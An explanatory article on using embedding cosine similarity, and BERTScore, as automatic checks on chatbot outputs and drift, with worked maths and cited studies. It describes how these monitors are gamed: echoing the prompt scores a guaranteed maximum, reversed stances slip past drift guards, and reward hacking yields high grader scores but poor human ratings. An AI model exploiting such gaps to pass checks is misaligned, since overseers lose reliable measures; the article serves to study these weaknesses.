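# Embedding similarity as an oversight signal and how it gets gamed

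## What similarity scores compute and what they are asked to oversee

Embedding similarity measures how alike two texts are. A trained model, the encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. A short formula then compares the two embeddings and gives a single score, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. Search engines use this score to rank documents. Chatbot developers also use it as an oversight signal, an automatic measurement used to decide whether a model's output is allowed through, flagged or sent to a person for review, though a score that ranks search results well may not be suitable for oversight.

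### From text to number

Embeddings rest on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who sees the word only in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can get much the same result by counting nearby words. In Wikipedia, "information" occurs near "pie" 5 times, near "data" 3,982 times and near "computer" 3,325 times, so the list (5, 3982, 3325) is a crude embedding of "information". The list for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the one for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2).

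To compare two such lists, picture each as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists' numbers position by position and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Cosine depends only on direction, so doubling a to (6, 8) leaves it at 0.96 because both the top and the bottom double. The arrow (4, −3) is at a right angle to a, so its cosine with a is 0, and (−3, −4) points the opposite way, so its cosine with a is −1.

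The same sum on the Wikipedia counts gives 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry".

Newer encoders learn their numbers. Word2vec, an early method, starts with a list of random numbers for each word and reads through a large body of text. When "apricot" appears near "jam", the program moves their lists a little closer together and moves the list for "apricot" away from those of words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". The text needs no human labels, and no single number in a finished list has a clear meaning. Current encoders produce one list for a whole sentence or passage. The smaller of OpenAI's two text-embedding-3 models returns 1,536 numbers by default, and the larger returns 3,072.

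Two texts can be close in an embedding space because they are similar or only because they are related. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the difference with coffee and a cup, which share almost no features but belong to the same everyday event. OpenAI describes the distance between two embeddings as a measure of relatedness, the looser of the two terms. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Promptfoo's *Similarity (embeddings)* notes that text embeddings mostly score between 0 and 1. How high unrelated texts score depends on the encoder, so a score such as 0.7 means little without checking what else that encoder scores at 0.7.

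### Three comparisons that share one formula

The formula accepts any two texts. What the score can show depends on which two a developer feeds in, and three pairings are common.

One check measures the similarity between the prompt and the response. The monitoring toolkit in WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* computes this score by default and records it as the response's relevance to the prompt, with higher scores meaning greater relevance. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* marks an output invalid when the cosine similarity falls below a threshold, which is 0.5 in the example code. Both companies illustrate the check with a question about what mitochondria do in a cell and a reply about the Eiffel Tower. This is about the easiest case possible, since the reply is completely off topic. A related check in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* compares the prompt with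 questions that a model reconstructs from the response.

Some developers also treat a low score as a warning of hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the source material. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that embedding-based detectors rely on the assumption that a faithful output should lie close to its sources in the shared space. A prompt is a doubtful substitute for a source, because a question usually does not contain its own answer.

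A reference-based score compares the response with an answer that someone has already judged good. The tool in LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* passes a response if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8, and it does not use the user's question. BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token, and the cosine option in OpenAI's *Graders* are also reference-based. OpenAI has scheduled graders in evaluation workflows to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directs users to Promptfoo, which offers the same kind of check.

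In LlamaIndex's own demonstration, the reply "The sky is typically blue" scores 0.87 against a paragraph explaining why the sky is blue and passes, while an apology for lacking enough context scores 0.72 and fails. But with a different encoder and a threshold of 0.6, the incorrect reply "The sky is yellow" scores 0.92 against the reference "The sky is blue" and also passes. LlamaIndex notes that a high score does not imply a correct answer and that the method mainly captures "relevancy".

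Developers can also compare outputs with examples of text they do not want. WhyLabs' toolkit compares each response with a set of known refusals and keeps the highest similarity score, and Promptfoo has a test that fails when an output is too similar to any item on a list of canned answers.

The remaining pairing compares a response with other responses, usually earlier ones. tianpan.co's *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* (2026), a post for engineers, recommends embedding a daily sample of outputs, compressing each embedding to 64 numbers, comparing the results with a baseline from a known stable period, and investigating if the cosine falls below 0.82. The responses can also come from the same day. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* suggests testing consistency by asking a model the same question in several wordings, including some with typos, and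 averaging the cosines between the answers.

All three pairings produce a number on the same scale, often from the same line of code and under the same label of "semantic similarity", so they are easy to mix up. A score of 0.8 against the prompt is a sign that the reply is about the question's subject. The same score against a trusted answer is at least some evidence about the reply's content, and against last month's output it is evidence only that the output has changed little.

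### The two oversight jobs

Helpfulness is how far a response does what the user needed, which includes being correct and complete. To oversee it, a score has to rank helpful replies above unhelpful ones. The hard part is ranking replies that are all on topic, as current chatbots' replies usually are. The score also needs a threshold that works across questions. If good answers to short factual questions scored around 0.5 and bad answers to long questions around 0.7, no single threshold could separate good from bad, even if the score ranked the replies to each question perfectly.

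Drift is a change over time in a model's outputs, or in the instructions or goals it acts on. It can happen when a provider replaces the model behind a service, when a developer edits the standing instructions, or when an AI agent rewrites its own notes during a long task. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes a guard against drift caused by an agent's rewriting. The guard compares an instruction with a rewritten version, computes drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and raises an alarm when drift is above 0.4, or equivalently when the cosine is below 0.60.

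A drift score should change when a model's behaviour changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only the wording or the users change. It does not have to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Changes in users are a problem for any method that samples daily output. If a shop's chatbot gets more questions about refunds in January, its answers that month will be different even though the underlying model is the same. AVsteady score also doesn't show that a model behaves well, because a model that gave bad advice during the baseline period and gives the same bad advice today has not drifted.

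For both jobs, the check usually works as Frias describes. It embeds two texts, computes the cosine of their embeddings, and compares it with a fixed threshold. In nine such checks that Frias read, the threshold ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

### Why developers use it, and one objection

Embedding text is cheap. At OpenAI's price for its smaller embedding model, one dollar covers about 62,500 pages, assuming roughly 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per page. A service that sends 100,000 one-page replies a day could embed them all for about $1.60 a day.

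The method is also fast. In Protect AI's tests on a short input, its scanner averaged between 36 and 161 milliseconds, depending on the machine and software, which is quick enough to run before the user sees the reply. Comparing many texts adds little time. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), which checks for hallucinations by comparing several answers to one question, encodes all the answers in one batch and calculates every pairwise similarity from the embeddings. For ten answers, this replaces 45 runs of a model that reads two texts at a time.

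Anthropic's guide calls human grading slow and expensive and advises developers to avoid it if possible. Prompt-response similarity needs only the prompt and the response, and a drift check needs only a store of old outputs, so both can run on live traffic. A reference-based score bears most directly on correctness, but it usually can't run on live traffic because someone must first have written a good answer to that particular question. When users ask new questions, that leaves the other two methods, neither of which compares the response with a trusted answer.

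*Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) argues that they are not useful for most AI applications. Its example is an assistant for real-estate agents that suggests showings that are not available. Such a suggestion is on topic and may read well, so a generic similarity score will not catch the error, but a few lines of code that check availability will. The post recommends studying an application's actual errors and then writing pass/fail tests for them, either in code or with an LLM judge (a language model that rates responses). It makes exceptions for search and recommendation, and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is. The advice comes from practice and includes no measurements, so it does not establish how often similarity scores miss such errors or whether some encoders miss fewer.

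### One question, four replies

A parent asks a chatbot, "Can I give my 8-month-old honey for a cough?" The medical answer is settled. Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ), in *Honey—never for babies under age 1*, tells parents never to give honey before the first birthday, even in cooking, because it can cause infant botulism, a serious form of food poisoning. Here are four replies the parent might get.

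| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | No. Honey can cause infant botulism, a serious illness, in babies under one year old. Ask your doctor what is safe for the cough. |
| Wrong but on topic | Yes. A little honey is a safe and gentle way to soothe a cough in an 8-month-old. |
| Echo | You would like to know whether you can give your 8-month-old honey for a cough. Giving honey to an 8-month-old for a cough is something many parents ask about. |
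| Polite refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't advise on giving honey to an 8-month-old with a cough. A pediatrician will be able to help you. |

All four responses are topically relevant because they are about honey, babies and coughs, but only the first is helpful. The second is the dangerous one because a parent may act on it. The echo repeats the question instead of answering it. The refusal is evasive because it withholds what the parent asked for, though it does refer the parent to someone who knows.

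An overseer would want the correct reply ranked highest and the wrong one lowest. Prompt-response similarity provides little basis for that ranking, because the echo contains nearly every word of the question, while the most important word in the correct reply, "botulism", does not appear in the question. A reference-based score is better suited, because INSPQ's advice could serve as the reference, but the wrong reply covers the same subject as that advice and differs from it mainly in whether the answer is yes or no. A drift check has to detect when a model that gave the correct reply in spring gives the wrong one in autumn, without flagging a model that only rewords the same warning.

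The replies so far come from a model that was not optimized for the score. In ordinary replies, similarity to the question and helpfulness may well go together. Once a developer selects or trains replies for a high score, though, the process favors anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps, and echoing the question is an easy way to raise it. OpenAI describes the same failure in training, which it calls grader hacking or reward hacking, where the model gets high scores from the automatic grader and low scores from human experts.

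## What theory says a similarity score can and cannot show

An exact copy of the prompt always gets the highest possible prompt-response similarity, provided that one encoder processes both texts. The proof is short. Scale both embeddings to length 1, which leaves the angle between them unchanged, and call the results u and v. The squared distance between them is

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 × cosine(u, v)

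A squared distance cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when u and v are identical. An encoder gives the same text the same embedding, so a response that copies the prompt scores exactly 1, the highest possible score. The correct reply about honey could match that score only if its embedding pointed in the same direction as that of the parent's question, and then the score could not be used to distinguish the question from its answer.

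The proof does not depend on the encoder's size or training, so a better encoder does not solve the problem. A new formula does not solve it either if it also gives identical embeddings its top score. For example, *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes replacing cosine with recos, which gives a perfect score to any two embeddings whose numbers rank in the same order, so a copied prompt still gets a perfect score.

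The proof covers only exact copies of the question. A polite rewording may also outscore a good answer, depending on the encoder, and experiments that select responses for similarity have measured how often this happens.

A copy of the question is no longer guaranteed the top score when one encoder handles questions and another handles answers. Suppose the question encoder turns the honey question into (1, 0), while the answer encoder turns the botulism warning into (0.8, 0.6) and a copy of the question into (0.6, 0.8). The warning then scores 0.8 and the copy scores 0.6. If the answer encoder's two outputs were swapped, the copy would score higher. The formula allows either result, so the outcome depends on the examples used to train the two encoders.

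Some encoders fall in between, using one network for both texts but labeling each text by its role. The Hugging Face download page for *E5-large*, a free encoder, tells developers to put "query: " before a question and "passage: " before a text that might answer it. These labels make a copied prompt slightly different from the original, so its score can drop below 1. For comparing paraphrases, the page recommends "query: " on both sides. If a developer uses that setting for a relevance check, an exact copy of the prompt is again guaranteed to score 1.

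### Topic and stance in one number

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make a broader case against taking similarity scores at face value. They write about social science, where researchers use cosine similarity to measure things like novelty and bias. The "proxy presumption" is their name for treating a geometric quantity as the concept of interest without checking that the two correspond. They argue that an embedding mixes the property researchers want to measure with topic, style, length and whatever else varies between texts.

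They start from a generous assumption, an ideal encoder that keeps the wanted property in one part of the embedding, c, and everything else in another part, z. For texts i and j, the cosine is then

cosine = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / (√(|cᵢ|² + |zᵢ|²) × √(|cⱼ|² + |zⱼ|²))

The formula adds the two parts into one total, and if z is much longer than c, the total mostly reflects z.

Suppose the score is meant to compare stance, and both embeddings have length 1, with topic making up 0.9 of the squared length and stance 0.1. Two texts on the same topic get 0.9 from the topic part. If their stances are exactly opposite, the stance part contributes −0.1 and the score is 0.8, the lowest these two texts can get. If the encoder places the stances at a right angle instead, the stance part contributes nothing and the score is 0.9.

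If stance accounts for a share s of an embedding's squared length, completely reversing only the stance gives a cosine similarity of 1 − 2s. Frias's drift guard, which uses a cosine cutoff of 0.60, would catch such a reversal only if stance accounted for more than a fifth of the squared length.

A stricter threshold may not help. Suppose a faithful rewrite keeps the stance but uses different vocabulary, so its topic part has a cosine of only 0.75 with the original's. The rewrite scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.775, which is below the reversal's 0.8. Any threshold high enough to catch the reversal would also flag the faithful rewrite.

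These shares are invented for the example. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) report that sentence encoders group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic. This is evidence that stance has a small share in practice. To address this, they fine-tuned encoders on arguments for and against controversial claims, which suggests that the share depends on training. Controlled tests with small edits measure the weakness more directly.

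Real embeddings are not divided into labeled parts, but *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find axes with recognizable meanings. The cosine then becomes a sum with one term per axis, so a developer could look up which shared meanings produced a high score.

Whether topic is a nuisance depends on what the check is for. If it is meant to catch off-topic replies, such as one about the Eiffel Tower to a question about mitochondria, it should measure topic, and an encoder that gives topic 0.9 of the embedding's length is a good choice.

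### When training leaves the shares open

In linear matrix factorization, training does not determine how much weight each dimension of an embedding gets. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies this class of models, which recommender systems use to predict which items a user will like. The prediction is the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding. If you double one dimension of every item's embedding and halve the same dimension of every user's, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

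For example, the item embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first dimension turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If the first dimension were topic and the second stance, topic's share of each embedding's squared length would rise from a half to four-fifths without changing any prediction. Steck and colleagues show that one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

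It is unclear how far this applies to text encoders. Embeddings can be freely rescaled under one common training objective, but another gives a single set of cosines. Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosine itself as a remedy, and developers train many sentence encoders this way. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they prove nothing about such networks.

### The rotation argument

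Li and colleagues also argue that training on unlabeled text cannot isolate a concept at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Hidden factors produce each document. One number, c, stands for the concept, and a list of numbers, z, stands for everything else.
2. The factors are independent and each follows the same bell curve. Plotted together, they form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.
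3. Training depends only on which documents occur. The model gets no hint about which factor is which.

Rotating the cloud doesn't change its shape, because it is round. A second model could therefore use the rotated factors, undo the rotation before producing any text, and produce exactly the same documents as the first. With a single nuisance factor and a 45-degree rotation, the second model's first factor is (c − z)/√2, an equal mix of the concept c and the nuisance z. Both models fit the text equally well, so no amount of text is enough to tell which one training has found.

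Li and colleagues build on *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), which proves a similar result for any distribution with independent factors, not only a round cloud. Locatello's team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They add that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice.

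The rotation argument is a weak objection to cosine similarity, though. Rotating every embedding leaves the angles between them unchanged, so both models would give the same cosines. The argument applies to attempts to read a concept off a single coordinate. The topic-and-stance sum is the stronger objection to scores that compare whole embeddings.

The premise about training also fails for most encoders in these checks, because developers train them on pairs of texts that belong together, and choosing the pairs is a way of supplying labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that training on pairs can separate what the two members always share, called "content", from what can differ, called "style". The training pulls the members of each pair together and spreads the embeddings out as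 widely as possible. With unlimited data, and if every style factor sometimes changes, the resulting embedding contains all of the content and none of the style. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) extends the idea to pairs in which each member has its own encoder.

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, the embeddings predicted content almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.98. They also predicted style with an R² of 0.80 when style depended on content, as it often does in real text. In tests on images, the embeddings identified the type of object poorly, scoring 0.42, when two views of a scene differed only in color, but scored at least 0.97 when the views differed in both color and cropping. The experiments did not include text.

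Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that some function could recover the shared information from the embedding, and cosine may not be that function. If an encoder gave equal weight to ten shared factors, nine about topic and one about stance, reversing only the stance would again give a score of 0.8.

### What the training pairs teach

Contrastive training pairs each text with one true partner and raises its similarity to that partner relative to its similarity to other texts. Two texts end up near each other if they would have made a likely pair, so what a high score means depends on the kind of pair used in training.

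An encoder trained on paraphrases places texts close together when they mean the same thing, so it should place the echo of the honey question nearest to that question. Other encoders are trained on adjacent passages in a document. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* that OpenAI trained an earlier set of embeddings this way. Adjacent passages usually share a subject, but one rarely answers the other.

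Training an encoder on pairs of questions and answers suits a helpfulness check better. An example on the E5-large page pairs "how much protein should a female eat" with a passage that recommends 46 grams a day for most women. An encoder trained on enough such pairs could learn to match questions about amounts with passages containing numbers, and might rank a copy of the question below a real answer.

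Training would still do little to teach the encoder which answer is right. The other texts in training mostly answer different questions, such as ones about mortgages or volcanoes, so the encoder can match the honey question to INSPQ's advice just by recognizing that both are about honey and babies. Telling "no" from "yes" would help only if training also included wrong answers to the same question, and then the encoder would have to learn the medical fact too.

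### The same score from different encoders

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be 0 if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. Instead, they occupied a narrow cone, and in GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. If random words average 0.99, two words that score 0.95 are unusually different. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average for random pairs from every score.

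Sentence encoders also vary widely. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 models, five of which appear below. The last column gives the share of total variation in the embedding's largest single dimension.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share in largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.002 |
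| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.150 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.411 |

A fixed similarity threshold doesn't carry over from one encoder to another. Two unrelated instructions that scored E5-large's average cosine of 0.696 would pass Frias's guard, but at MiniLM-L6's average they would fall far below its cutoff. A typical off-topic reply scored with E5-large would also pass Protect AI's example threshold of 0.5. A user quoted in Hugging Face's *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences* got 0.79 from E5 for "armadillo" and "read", and 0.82 for "here" and the random letters "ajkshdk".

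E5's high scores come from a training setting called the temperature, which divides each cosine before training compares their exponentials. According to Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, the usual temperature for sentence encoders is 0.05 and E5's is 0.01. If a text's true partner scores 0.05 higher than another text, the usual setting weights the partner e, or about 2.7, times as heavily, while E5's weights it e⁵, or about 148, times as heavily. Tiny gaps between scores are therefore enough for training, so the scores bunch together. E5's developers say that only the order of the scores matters. That is reasonable for search, where a program picks the top results, but an oversight check that compares one score with a fixed threshold has no ranking to use.

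Subtracting the average corrects for differences in the encoders' baseline scores but not in their spread. A perfect match scores only about 0.3 above a random pair on E5-large, but almost 1 above on MiniLM-L6. A developer could instead use labeled examples to set a separate threshold for each encoder, but this would require some of the human work that the method was supposed to save. Even then, one threshold may not suit all texts. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines from BERT understate the similarity of common words compared with human judgments.

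Later work has narrowed Ethayarajh's finding. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced the crowding to a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, rather than to the whole space. The survey in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites evidence that embeddings can be both crowded overall and evenly spread within local clusters. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning made the crowding worse while performance on similarity tests improved.

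Parupudi's results help explain when crowding does harm. He tested 19 similarity formulas on seven sets of sentence pairs with human labels. The best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten encoders without a dominant dimension, which include E5-large, and by 0.055 on the nine with one. Removing the ten most dominant directions from those nine raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated most of the alternatives' advantage. Removing ten random directions left most of that advantage in place.

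Ai, by contrast, reports that recos beats cosine consistently across 11 models. Parupudi did not test recos, but did test another formula based on the order of the numbers, which gained 0.053 on the crowded encoders and nothing on the rest. The benefit of recos may therefore depend on the encoder too.

An encoder that spreads its embeddings well can still miss differences in meaning. Across Parupudi's ten encoders, cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.593 with human labels of whether Quora questions were duplicates, but only 0.236 on PAWS, a test that scrambles word order to create misleading pairs.

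### One number for relevance and originality

Creativity researchers use the same comparison but treat low similarity as a good sign. In tests of divergent thinking, people respond to a prompt with ideas, such as new uses for a brick. The method in Openscoring's *Semantic Scoring*, an online tool for these tests, measures originality as the distance between the prompt and the response in embedding space. On this scale, the Eiffel Tower reply to the question about mitochondria would score as highly original.

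A large distance between a prompt and a response can reasonably be read as originality or as error, depending on the setting. People who take a creativity test are usually trying to answer it, so a large distance may well come from an unusual idea. When a chatbot malfunctions, the same distance may come from a reply to the wrong question. The distance alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. Openscoring calls its distance measure well validated, but for most uses it now recommends scoring with a language model, which agrees more closely with human raters (a correlation of 0.81).

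Li and colleagues' answer to this kind of ambiguity is a protocol for testing construct validity, the degree to which a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure. Researchers first define the concept and list the nuisances, then design the score to limit the nuisances' influence, and then report up to five kinds of evidence:

- The score stays stable when someone changes the encoder or other minor choices.
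- It agrees with an independent measure of the same concept.
- Topic, length and style do not explain it away, and it adds information beyond them.
- It separates clear high cases from clear low ones.
- It predicts later outcomes that the concept should affect.

In an audit of 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text, Li and colleagues found solid evidence of stability in 11 and solid agreement with an independent measure in one. None of the 17 fully showed that its measure was distinct from the nuisances. Several of the papers introduce labeled datasets or classifiers rather than similarity scores, so the audit is better evidence of habits in the field than of how often cosine similarity fails.

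Their own trial of the protocol shows how hard the test for nuisances is to interpret. They used sentence embeddings to estimate whether Reddit comments express gratitude, and eight variants of the score agreed well with each other. Topic features explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained about 2%. The 78% is not clear evidence of serious contamination, because the topic features came from word counts, which include words such as "thanks" that themselves express gratitude. Adding the score to topic, length and style also raised the rate at which a random grateful comment ranked above a random other comment from 96.6% to 98.3%.

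A developer could run the same test on a helpfulness check. People would rate a sample of responses, and the developer would try to predict their ratings, first from topic and length alone and then with the similarity score included. If including the score did not improve predictions for new responses, it would add nothing useful beyond topic and length.

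## How well BERTScore and related scores agree with human ratings

Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly compared BERTScore, a reference-based score, with human ratings, mostly of translations. It agrees well with people about which translation system is better on average, but much less well about which of two translations of the same sentence is better. The second result is the relevant one for oversight, because an oversight check has to judge single responses.

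### Matching token by token

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives each token its own embedding, whereas most of the checks described so far use one embedding for the whole text. An encoder such as BERT computes each token's embedding from the whole text, so "bank" gets one embedding in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between every token embedding in the response and every token embedding in the reference.

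Suppose the reference is "never feed babies honey" and the response is "avoid honey". The cosines below are invented for the example.

| | never | feed | babies | honey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| honey | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each token is matched to whichever token in the other text is most similar to it, even if another token has the same match. This is called greedy matching. It leads to three scores:

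- Recall averages the best match for each reference token, which is the highest number in each column: (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.70.
- Precision averages the best match for each response token, which is the highest number in each row: (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 1.19 / 1.55 = 0.77.

Precision is higher because both words in the response have a good match in the reference. Recall is lower because the response never mentions babies or feeding.

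Developers can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it, so a token found in half of them gets 0.69 and one found in 1% of them gets 4.6. If the four reference tokens had weights of 1, 2, 2 and 5, recall would be (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 5) / 10 = 0.75. This is higher than the unweighted score because "honey", the rarest word, has the best match. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, this weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes didn't.

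The last step, rescaling, is also optional. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, for the same reason that cosines from some encoders do. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and encoder, and used their average score as a baseline b. The rescaled score is (score − b) / (1 − b), so with b = 0.6, a recall of 0.70 becomes 0.25. Random pairs now average 0 and a perfect match still scores 1, which makes the scores easier to read. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses or any correlation with human ratings.

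A baseline computed from random web sentences is also easy to exceed. The wrong answer "Always feed babies honey" repeats three of the reference's four tokens, so it will score far above that baseline.

### The 2019 validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on data from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation that collects human ratings of competing systems. The 2018 data covered 149 systems and 14 language pairs. For each language pair, they checked whether a system's average BERTScore rose with its average human rating, and whether the translations of a sentence that people preferred also scored higher on BERTScore.

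They answered the first question with Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. For the second, they used Kendall correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs ranked the same way people ranked them minus the share ranked the opposite way. The main comparison was with BLEU, an older score that counts short word sequences shared with the reference. The table gives the results for translation into English from five languages.

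| From | Systems | BERTScore, whole systems | BLEU, whole systems | BERTScore, single translations | BLEU, single translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| Czech | 5 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.404 | 0.233 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.264 | 0.178 |
| Turkish | 5 | 0.499 | 0.657 | 0.292 | 0.145 |

BERTScore agreed with human ratings of single translations better than BLEU, which counts shared words, in all five languages. For German, it also agreed better than RUSE (0.550 to 0.498), even though RUSE was trained on human ratings and BERTScore was not.

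The single-translation figures are still low for a check that has to judge one output at a time. The Kendall correlation of 0.550 for German means that BERTScore ordered about 78% of the pairs as people did, where guessing would get 50%. For Chinese, the correlation of 0.264 means about 63%, even though the system-level correlation was 0.988.

The Turkish result shows how much a correlation across five systems can change with the variant of the score. On the same translations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.499 for F1, 0.054 for recall alone, and 0.826 for F1 with rare words weighted more heavily.

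A score can correlate highly with human ratings across systems and still not rank the best system first. Zhang and colleagues built 10,000 artificial systems by choosing, for each sentence, one of the real systems' translations at random. For Russian, BERTScore's correlation with the human ratings of these mixtures was 0.985. But when they drew 100 mixtures at a time, the one with the highest BERTScore also had the highest human rating only 26% of the time, compared with 23% for BLEU and an expected 1% for random guessing. For German, BERTScore's rate was 82%.

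Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on image captions, using 12 systems from a 2015 competition and about five human-written reference captions per image. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with each system's share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, compared with 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. They recommend F1 for translation, but a developer who also used it for captions would have picked a much weaker score than recall. They warn that no single setup is clearly best and that users should consider their own domain and language.

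### Why averages agree better than single scores

Averaging a score over many responses reduces its random error, because the errors on individual responses tend to cancel out. Suppose that BERTScore's error on a single response is typically five times as large as the real differences in quality between systems. If systems are compared on one response each, the correlation between score and true quality would be 1/√(1 + 25), or about 0.20. Averaging 1,000 responses per system divides the variance of the error by 1,000, which raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 0.025), or about 0.99, even though the score is no more accurate on any single response.

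A developer choosing between two models can average each model's scores over a large test set, but a check that decides whether a parent sees a single reply about honey must rely on that reply's score alone.

Averaging doesn't remove scoring errors that recur in every response. For example, if a system consistently copies the reference's usual phrasing but gets numbers wrong, the score can overrate all of its responses, which also inflates the average. The calculation above assumes there are no such recurring errors.

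The correlation also depends on which systems are tested. If a test includes one very bad system, any reasonable score will put it last, and that one point can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the score can't rank the others correctly. This is one reason later editions of WMT moved to measures based on ranking.

### BERTScore against trained metrics and LLM judges

Learned metrics, which developers train on past human ratings, outranked BERTScore in WMT's tests for several years, but the order changed in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scorers on about 20 translation systems per language pair. For most languages, human raters marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. The organizers deliberately chose difficult source texts, often whole paragraphs.

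The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system column measures how well a scorer agrees with people about which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is. The last column shows how often a scorer ranked two translations of the same text as people did, with ties counted.

| Scorer | How it works | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
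| BERTScore | matches token embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| chrF | counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | counts shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |

The LLM judges were best at comparing systems, while the older reference-based scores were best at comparing single translations. Lavie and colleagues call the second result surprising and say it needs more analysis. chrF, which uses no embeddings, did as well as BERTScore, so the result doesn't favor embeddings in particular.

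BERTScore's 0.553 is also less impressive than it looks, because picking the better translation in each pair at random would score about 0.40. That estimate comes from a control the organizers included, which scores translations from the source text alone. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it is right only when the human raters tied. It got 0.193, so about 19% of pairs were ties, and random picks would be right on half of the rest. Another control, a trained model that used only the translation, without the source or a reference, got 0.494. BERTScore, which compares the translation with a professional's version, did only 0.059 better.

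Claude 4's score of 0.352 is below that of a coin flip, probably because of ties more than poor judgment. An LLM judge that gives many translations the same round number predicts ties where people rarely gave them, and each of these ties usually counts as a mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are also well behind current models, so these figures are a poor guide to what an LLM judge can do now.

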